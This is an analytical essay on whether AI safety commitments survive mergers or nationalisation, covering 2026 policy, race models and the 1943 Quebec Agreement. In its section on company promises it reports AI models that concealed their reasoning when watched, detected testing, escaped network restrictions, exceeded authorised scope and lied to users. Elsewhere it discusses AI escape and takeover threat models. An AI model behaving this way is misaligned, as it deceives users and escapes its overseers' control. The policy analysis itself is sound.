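# Whether safety commitments survive when strategic projects are merged or nationalised

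## What would change if AI programmes were merged or nationalised

A handful of private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known of these frontier developers. Each has published safety commitments, which are promises to test, limit, delay or refuse something because it could cause serious harm. Company managers wrote those promises and can rewrite them. If anything holds a firm to its word, it is uncoordinated pressure from directors, regulators, courts, journalists, customers, and employees who can leave for a rival.

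Consolidation would bring several AI programmes under one owner, one contractor or one directing authority. Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or full control of a company or industry, gets most of the attention, largely because the Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb) is a familiar example. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast a similar project for AI in a widely read 2024 essay. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies. Kalash argues that nationalisation starts with smaller steps, such as equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government orders and national-security vetoes, and that by this measure it has already begun.

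Soft nationalisation usually means state control that grows slowly through contracts, ownership stakes, security rules and review, without a takeover. The term is useful because a government can decide what a company builds without owning any of it, or own a stake without having any say. Control matters more than ownership for safety commitments, because a promise to refuse has value only while the person who made it can still refuse.

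### The degrees of consolidation

Contract terms are the mildest form of state control. The government buys AI services and attaches conditions, but the company still owns its models, chooses what to train and can turn the business down. Either side can use the contract to set safety limits, and the two may disagree about them, as Anthropic and the US Department of War did over a military contract in 2026. The risk is that a company that earns most of its money from one ministry will find it very expensive to refuse.

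The state can also become a part-owner by taking equity stakes. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the US government might take direct stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, read this as an endorsement of the case that Senator Bernie Sanders had made days earlier. Sanders's plan put the public share at 50%. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, which it presented as a way for citizens to share in the gains from AI. The US government already held a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and the Indian government was reportedly considering a small holding in Sarvam AI, which had benefited from public support.

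The stakes proposed in the two plans would give their holders very different powers. A holder of 50% with ordinary votes can in practice decide who sits on the board, which can keep or scrap a safety policy, while a holder of 5% without votes only collects money. Even the smaller stake creates a conflict of interest. Kalash warns that officials may hesitate to investigate an AI developer, or to hold it liable, when the government is one of its shareholders. To limit this conflict, Kalash wants any stake held in a ring-fenced public fund, separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, with voting rights capped or suspended. Kalash also suggests that governments that invest public money should negotiate escrow for safety documentation, so that it remains available if the company fails.

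The third degree is compelled supply. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a US president can require firms to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other work. A company under such an order keeps its shareholders and other customers but cannot refuse the order. Compelled supply therefore does more damage to a commitment such as "we will not provide this" than a passive 5% holding does, even though the state owns none of the company. The degrees are ordered roughly by how much the state or a single owner controls, which is only a rough guide to what happens to commitments.

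Two AI developers can merge without government involvement, and someone then has to choose between their safety policies. Contracts and debts normally pass to the new owner by law, but a policy published on a website generally does not unless a regulator or customer has made it legally binding.

In the fifth degree, the single contractor, the state picks one firm or consortium to do all the most advanced work, usually behind security clearances, and the other developers stop or become suppliers. Researchers who object then have no other employer in their field, and secrecy rules may bar them from explaining their objections to outsiders. In the last degree, full state ownership, the government owns the models and the computers and employs the researchers. It is then both builder and customer, and quite possibly regulator too. A single AI programme, in which one state-directed body does all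 of a country's or an alliance's most advanced development, could take either of these two forms.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has stayed near the mild end. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In early June, Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, which pleased advocates of market-led development, according to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026).

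On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor models in training and deployment and stop them from hacking; an internal team that checks the controls; an independent external auditor; and an independent board committee that receives the reports. On legislation, the signatories said only that it may make sense over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, which leaves each company free to choose its own auditor.

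The White House announced deadlines later, after meeting the signatories on 3 December. It said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is softer. In the statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, companies "will aim to" have a committee review compliance, also by 31 January 2027.

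Crowell & Moring also report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competing firms that agree to slow down run a legal risk. A merged firm would avoid that risk because it would have no competitors to coordinate with, which is one way consolidation could make caution easier.

Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War's research chief and the director of the federal personnel office, so the leadership includes both a regulator and a large potential customer. Hindustan Times reports that the charter covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the consequences of excessive regulation, and whether laboratories should be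 legally required to report security breaches to the government. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

The Force has 120 days to report. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the count starts from Trump's announcement, or 12 February if it starts from 15 October, when Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force had adopted its charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the start of work in mid-October, which favours the later date. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions and civil enforcement.

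None of these American measures creates a single AI programme. They leave development with the companies and call for information, audits and meetings. Kalash's July survey of foreign efforts includes no merged programme either. It covers public computing power in India, AI "gigafactories" in the European Union, sovereign wealth money in the Gulf, and critical-infrastructure status for data centres in Britain.

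China, the obvious comparison, does not fit the picture of one state laboratory either. Kalash describes Chinese AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project, yet private firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek build competing models. The state steers them through shareholdings and regulation. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to name a director. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Where courts and regulators answer to the same ruling party, a 1% stake may give the state more influence than a 50% stake would in an American company. The Chinese system has plenty of checking but very little outside oversight, meaning checks by someone the directing authority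 can neither command nor dismiss.

### How company promises fared in 2026

No merger or takeover has yet tested the American companies' safety commitments, but these have changed a good deal anyway. Any claim that consolidation would destroy them has to account for those changes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the company's precautions to how dangerous its models had become. It used to include a promise to pause whenever a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to contain them, but version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, does not. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), an anonymous web page critical of the company, a pause now depends on Anthropic's own leadership finding both that the company is at the front of the race and that the danger has become material. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others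 went ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

The critical post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the policy change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. Its writer wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models, but still thinks that stopping because of the old policy would have been a mistake, since the company would have seemed to be acting only on a careless promise. So even people who agree with a pledge's aim may not want it honoured when the time comes to act on it.

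OpenAI has acted on some safety concerns and released a model despite others. After finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions. The Wall Street Journal also reported that the company had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

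Rodriguez also points to a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, which allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The clause makes race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to cut precautions in order to finish first, part of company policy. A single programme would have no domestic competitor to cite, but it could still cite a foreign one.

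The newest promise is to admit embedded evaluators, independent examiners who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress, and OpenAI followed. Evaluators were at work by 2 December, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found that the laboratories had not granted the full access they had promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and such access is expensive and annoying to provide. The laboratories were therefore falling short of the promise within three months, despite goodwill on all sides. thezvi also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and kept its scaling policy as a separate document.

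In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law to address the weakness of voluntary promises. It would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and powers to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, held back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

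These drawbacks matter. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a field where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, that Amodei says much about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. The objection applies more strongly to a single state programme than to the law Amodei proposes, because under such a law the officials would at least be checking somebody else's work.

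Competition that year led to OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge. Amodei says competition can also encourage safety, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. This is plausible, but the only account comes from Amodei, who benefits from it. The effect requires at least two employers, so putting all the programmes under one contractor or ministry would remove recruits' leverage as well as the domestic pressure to cut corners.

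### Four questions for every case

Earlier consolidations in atomic energy, spaceflight and electricity can be set beside the AI companies of 2026 with the help of four questions.

1. Who promised what? A founder's assurance, a published policy, a contract clause and a statute are all commitments, but they lapse in different ways. An assurance may go when the founder does, while a statute needs a vote to repeal it.
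2. Who outside the programme could enforce the promise? The Accord's auditors are a borderline case, because the company that hires an auditor can usually choose another one next year.
3. What happened to the people who objected? Dissent may go through official channels, or take the form of resignation or disclosure. Much depends on whether the objector could find comparable work afterwards and could legally explain the objection to anyone.
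4. What happened to safety itself? Accidents, exposures and near misses need a separate count, since a promise can lapse without anyone coming to harm, and a programme that keeps all its promises can still have a disaster.

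## The arguments for and against a single AI programme

People who call for a single AI programme have different reasons, and the best-known official proposal is about speed. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation as one sign of how widely Americans have come to believe that a race with China is under way.

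Leopold Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to win, but he makes the fullest case for consolidation as a way of keeping control. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government need not employ the researchers. He expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The joint venture would be a single contractor, one step short of full state ownership.

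Two proposals from 2026 start from distrust of the AI companies' owners. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the government should step in if the two companies fail as investments. Their research would move to something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and their computing would run like a public water or power utility. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national-security journalist Ackerman (2026) would seize the companies whether or not they fail, without compensation, using the Defense Production Act. The legal route looks weak, because the Act compels supply without transferring ownership, and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. But Ackerman's argument that elected governments, rather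 than a few owners, should control a dangerous technology does not depend on the Act.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has partly agreed. In March 2026 he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, according to Futurism, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Anthropic was then in open dispute with the Pentagon, and Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, had just warned that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. An offhand remark made at such a time is weak evidence that Altman supports a single programme.

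No single programme could satisfy all these people. Schneier and Sanders want open, transparent models and would give up AGI as a goal. Aschenbrenner wants researchers in a guarded building, working towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) before China gets there. A company's promise to publish its safety tests might survive in the programme Schneier and Sanders want, but it would almost certainly lapse in Aschenbrenner's.

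### What one programme would make easier to control

Aschenbrenner's argument from public authority is the easiest to accept. Democracies do not let chief executives command nuclear weapons, and he thinks neither chief executives nor non-profit boards should command superintelligence, which he expects to be at least as important militarily. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, but he writes that the AI companies' own arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is presumably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

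Courts and legislators can restrain a government only when they know what it is doing. Aschenbrenner notes in a footnote that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project. That would give the Senate a say in who runs the programme, but it would not give anyone outside the programme the power to enforce a safety promise afterwards.

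His second argument concerns model weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computers can copy and run. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect them against the full force of Chinese espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer already, though outsiders cannot check this. Its writers, who spent a year studying how to set up a national project, also warn that securing one would not be easy.

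*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines the security argument in more detail. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help to strengthen them. But it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it sooner and harder. It might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. In the note's toy example, three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people who could leak secrets, while a crash programme to beat China might hire 1,000.

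In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader answered Davidson and Hadshar with numbers the reader admitted were invented. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. If the thief divides the same effort among three projects, the chance at each might fall to 33%, but the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Davidson and Hadshar accept that one project would probably be more secure than several. They reply that several may still be secure enough, since they expect the US government could give two to five projects the second-highest level of protection on a common five-level scale, and perhaps the highest.

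They conclude that centralising would do more to keep weights away from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them. If they are right, the security benefit is real but smaller than Aschenbrenner claims, because he worries most about theft by China.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that a single programme should also make it easier for a government to slow or halt domestic work, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned for years about losing control of advanced AI. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers added that a single project, with no domestic competitor to fear, could stop to study a worrying sign, such as a model that appeared to be deceiving its makers,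 before building anything stronger.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project is easier to stop, but they doubt that those in charge would want to stop it. A government that merges its developers in order to beat China will have told voters that speed is vital, which may make it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if its lead has grown. The reason for setting up the programme therefore matters a great deal, and the Commission's programme would be founded with a mandate to race.

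### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalises the claim that having fewer teams in the race reduces the danger. It presents a small game-theoretic model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

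A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the leader's margin over the runner-up Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s being no greater than Δ/e. The leader's safety level in equilibrium is

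s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1.

The highest safety level the leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

The first row of the table gives the result for two domestic developers with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9 and a foreign rival at 0.6, with enmity of 0.5 among all three. The other rows show what happens after the two domestic developers merge, under different assumptions about the merged team and the rival.

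| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domestic developers, one foreign rival | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Merger at 1.0, nothing else changes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Merger at 1.0, enmity doubles | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Merger at 1.0, enmity doubles, rival speeds up to 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Merger, but bureaucracy lowers the merged team to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

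The merger helps a great deal if the rival does not react, because the runner-up is now well behind. Most of the gain disappears if the merger frightens the rival and its enmity doubles, and all of the gain disappears if the rival also speeds up.

The example favours mergers because it begins with two domestic developers that are almost level. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average danger when capabilities vary at random. If capabilities range from 0 up to the level of enmity, the chance of disaster is 83% with five teams, 75% with three and 67% with two. Fewer teams are still safer, but merging one pair reduces the danger only modestly.

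The paper assumes the same level of enmity between all developers, which also makes merging look better. The reasoning above involves only the runner-up's enmity, and two American companies are probably less hostile to each other than the American and Chinese governments are. If the domestic developers' enmity towards each other were only 0.25, the chance of disaster before the merger would be 60%, the same as after a merger that raised the foreign rival's enmity to 1.0. The merger would then not have reduced the risk.

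The danger also depends on what the teams know, and is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At enmity 0.5, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. "Racing to the Precipice" nonetheless recommends encouraging teams to merge as the most helpful way to reduce their number. The result on information is awkward for safety commitments, since publishing what one's models can do, as a commitment may require, also shows rivals how close the race is. The paper concedes that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

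Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have only fuzzy estimates of capabilities, hate some rivals more than others, be unsure how safe anything was, and adjust step by step instead of jumping to an equilibrium. Other omissions matter more for a decision about consolidation. In the model, a team without rivals chooses complete safety and achieves it, so the model cannot represent a monopoly that is careless, incompetent or working to a political deadline. Each team counts its own success as a full success however it then uses the technology, so the model includes no harm from concentration of power. It also leaves out theft, regulators and employees who resign. The model is a good reason to take a rival's reaction seriously, but its percentages are not forecasts.

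### The case against, and the replies

Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of several projects, and no competitor with the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because one project would get more of a president's limited attention than any of six would. Davidson and Hadshar fear that a small group could then use the technology to seize power. They worry especially about secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developers or a small clique, because few people outside a single project could detect them.

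Aschenbrenner would reply that private development also concentrates power, and in people nobody elected. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. Davidson and Hadshar themselves note that a fierce race gives chief executives an excuse to skip checks and balances. They also accept that a single project could have safeguards, such as limits on its political activity or a duty to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But they argue that competing companies have to offer good products to survive, while a monopoly's safeguards are only policy, which those in control can reverse. They had not seen a plan robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. The companies' voluntary promises have the same weakness, but a single project would have far more power and no competitors.

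China's reaction is harder to judge, because it depends on its intentions. Davidson and Hadshar expect that merging American AI projects would lead China to merge and speed up its own, and to steal more AI technology. They mention a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, as an extreme possibility. A reader objected that China has the same reason to steal stronger AI whoever builds it. Davidson and Hadshar replied that merging would itself signal to Beijing that Washington considers AGI decisive.

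Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this view with scores in *Against racing to AGI*. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer scores 4 and the other country 0. They object that racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner, and that one country's choice changes the other's. In October 2026, Rendall and the same two philosophers judged that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American project that aims at victory could start a race.

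Supporters of consolidation have two replies. The first is that a merger might lengthen the American lead by pooling computing power, and a country with a long lead can give up some of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner makes this argument. Davidson and Hadshar accept the logic but suspect that bureaucracy and China's response would cancel the gain. The second reply, from one of their readers, is that a government could centralise to make the technology safe rather than to beat China. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that this would make a difference but thought it much less likely. The American debate has so far supported their view, since the official recommendation of 2024 was for a race.

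Secrecy most directly affects dissent. The security Aschenbrenner calls for includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed government facilities and less freedom to leave. Each measure makes it harder to steal the weights, but also harder for employees to object in public. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, he could say openly that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts. A researcher with a security clearance who resigned over a skipped test might not be able to say which test it was.

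Admittedly, the companies already keep a good deal secret, even from the evaluators they have let in. A state programme could keep weights and methods secret and still release evidence about safety. But its own officials would decide what to release, and they would have an obvious interest in withholding anything embarrassing.

A single programme could also reduce the variety of safety research. Davidson thinks one responsible laboratory could change the whole field by finding and sharing a reliable way to align AI systems (make them pursue the goals their makers intend), or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power. He believes such evidence would be less likely to appear if only one of the five leading companies, chosen at random, remained.

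One reader supported him with the history of nuclear fusion, arguing that advocates of one reactor design, the ring-shaped tokamak, won the competition for public money for about half a century and left the alternatives short of funding. Another reader attributed fusion's recent revival to better magnets and electronics, which did not exist in the 1960s. They did not resolve the disagreement, and fusion probably deserves little weight here.

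The objection to Davidson's optimism is that companies have not shared much. The reader who pressed him hardest had seen no race to the top on safety and thought that firms would keep useful alignment methods as trade secrets. A single programme would have no commercial reason to hide a discovery from its own teams. It could also set several teams to work on the same problem, though its managers might prefer to back the approach they already believe in.

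In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes a broader version of the argument about variety. He opposes both outright and soft nationalisation. He regards markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try competing ideas and find out which work. Under state control, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. Thierer fears this would harm competition, innovation and free speech, and prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations.

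One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers thought that centralising AI development would slow progress enormously and considered this the most important argument for it. They found the position reasonable but do not share it, because a bureaucracy that slows everything down would also slow safety work. Thierer's worry about officials choosing technical solutions applies to safety too. An official who picks the wrong method of testing models would impose it on the whole programme, whereas if a company picks the wrong one, its competitors may notice.

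Even Aschenbrenner writes that he is not confident a government project would be competent. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for the US government to fund his early work on the chain reaction, and then got only $6,000. Pay is another problem. Schneier and Sanders would pay staff in line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees go elsewhere, but that only works if private laboratories still exist, and those laboratories would then have the best-paid researchers. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers stressed the thousands of small decisions involved in hiring, data, failed training runs and choosing which research to pursue. A single project would probably make these decisions less well than the best of several competing companies.

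A government can partly make up for its lack of expertise by using contractors, as Aschenbrenner proposes, because the researchers then still work under people who know how to manage them. He adds that the companies have not shown the competence or seriousness that their own warnings call for. Another reader feared that a president might appoint someone who did not care about the dangers at all, a problem that using a good contractor would not solve.

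### A tentative verdict against centralising

Davidson and Hadshar call AI development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. On this definition, a regulator who approves everybody's training runs has not centralised development. The definition matters because they compare a single project with several regulated ones, not with an unregulated race.

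Their firmest claim is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would do more harm than good. They think regulation could deal with the worst of the racing between Western companies, and that competition would sometimes push those companies towards more safety. Several projects could be secure enough with the government's help, and China's response would cancel much of whatever the United States gained. Centralising would therefore give little protection against losing control of AI, and it would create an extreme concentration of power.

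They acknowledge how this could be wrong. The government may be unable to protect several projects, or may never pass good regulation. China may not have enough chips to respond. Somebody may design a single project with checks that hold. They also put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and one reader thought the verdict depended on this estimate. The reader argued that if AI systems are likely to escape human control, the quality of the first project matters far more than how many others are close behind it, and that almost any human group in charge would be better than none. They replied that centralising could still make such an escape more likely by provoking China, and that some dictatorships might be worse than extinction.

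The reader who doubted Davidson's optimism about sharing also made a more general argument, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned, and since one misaligned system could be catastrophic, the world should draw as few balls as possible. If each draw carries a 5% risk, five independent projects carry about a 23% risk of producing at least one misaligned system. Davidson and Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right. They would also rather a misaligned system faced powerful aligned ones than had no equal.

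Both sides assume that each project's success or failure is largely independent of the others'. But the leading developers hire from one another and use similar methods, so they may well succeed or fail together. Extra projects would then add less danger than the urn model suggests, but also fewer new ideas than Davidson hopes for.

Davidson and Hadshar also reject the common claim that a single project is inevitable and that people might as well work on making it a good one. Training costs are rising, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it, the market could support a second project. Regulators could keep a leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Governments can also get what they want through defence contracts.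 In the two years after they wrote, American government involvement grew considerably and no merger followed. That fits their view, although two years is not long.

Davidson later changed his view a little. Several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, and people kept using them because they were so capable. He agreed with his critic that this counted against the idea that customers reward safety, and said other conversations had made him more worried about races. He doubted an ordinary government-led project would do much better, though a well-designed one under responsible people could do far better. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six.

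Davidson's answer is more useful than a plain yes or no. With two projects, an unhappy researcher can move to the other one, and each project has a competitor able to spot its mistakes. But the worked example with an 80% chance of disaster also starts with two domestic developers that are almost level. So Davidson's answer needs a regulator strong enough to restrain both, which the United States does not yet have.

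### A national project aimed at dominance

Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic than either side. They compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and use their own judgement to rate each for four dangers. One of these, "lock-in", means that a harmful state of affairs, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
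| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A national project carries less risk of misuse than lightly regulated companies do, since it could keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists. It carries more risk of war and lock-in, and no less risk of loss of control, because its staff would still be building something that nobody knows how to control, probably in a hurry.

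The comparison does not separate the effect of merging from the effect of the project's aims. Barnett and Scher's national project, based partly on Aschenbrenner's account, races to develop advanced AI and uses it to establish American control over AI development worldwide. A merged programme with more modest aims might deserve a lower rating for the risk of war. Barnett and Scher accept that softer versions are possible, with different leaders and less emphasis on military dominance, but they do not rate these separately.

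They list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise. China might overtake it. Dangerous capabilities might spread to terrorists or rogue states. Rivals might go to war or sabotage the work. Progress might stall for lack of chips or because current methods stop working. The AI might be misaligned, because alignment is hard or because the project rushed. Even a very capable AI might not give the United States a decisive advantage, for example because other countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Finally, the government might fail, through a power grab or because fear of a power grab left it unable to use what it had built.

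Merging the developers partly addresses the second of these and perhaps the first, but it adds to the last. Barnett and Scher would rather have the world build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them. They think a national project could help in one way, by switching to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt if it found its own strategy too dangerous.

They also ask which existing safety practices such a project should inherit. These could include safety teams, tests of dangerous capabilities, transparency, and if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific precaution once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They want people to improve these practices now, while the companies still run them, so that a national project would inherit better versions. They leave open for further research how each practice would be transferred and whether whistleblowers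 or outside verification could make the project keep its promises.

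## The merger of the British and American atomic projects, 1943 to 1948

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a national AI programme, was partly the product of a merger. Britain joined it in return for written promises about how the two countries would use the bomb. Britain had started first. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that 10 kilograms or less of uranium-235 would make a bomb as powerful as thousands of tons of dynamite. The British government authorised a weapons programme, code-named Tube Alloys, in 1941. British findings helped persuade the Americans to start the Manhattan Project in 1942, and with far more money and industry the Americans soon overtook the British.

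By early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing most of their results with Britain. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* records that Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, wrote to President Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins on 27 February to ask him to restore cooperation, and had to ask again on 20 March. Britain was therefore the weaker party when Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Under the agreement, Britain put its scientists and knowledge into the American effort and gave up plans to build large plants at home during the war.

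### The promises made at Quebec

The two leaders gave their reasons in the preamble, which Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces with the rest of the text. Pooling people and resources would produce a bomb sooner, and building the same plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste them. They then agreed on five points:

1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
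2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
3. Neither would pass information about the project to anyone else without the other's consent.
4. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, its president would set the terms on which Britain shared any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.
5. The two countries would collaborate fully to finish the bomb, under a Combined Policy Committee in Washington.

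Britain wanted the consent clause partly because it feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe, as a senior American official later explained to two senators. The clause settled who would control the weapon. Nobody at Quebec promised anything about accidents, radiation or the safety of workers, so the case is evidence about promises to limit or refuse a use of the weapon, but not about whether merged programmes have more accidents.

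Roosevelt and Churchill set different rules for different kinds of information. Committee members and their closest technical advisers could see everything, and scientists could talk freely to counterparts working on the same part of the research. Sharing information about the design and operation of large plants required case-by-case arrangements approved by the committee. Britain therefore had the weakest claim to the information it would need to build its own plants after the war.

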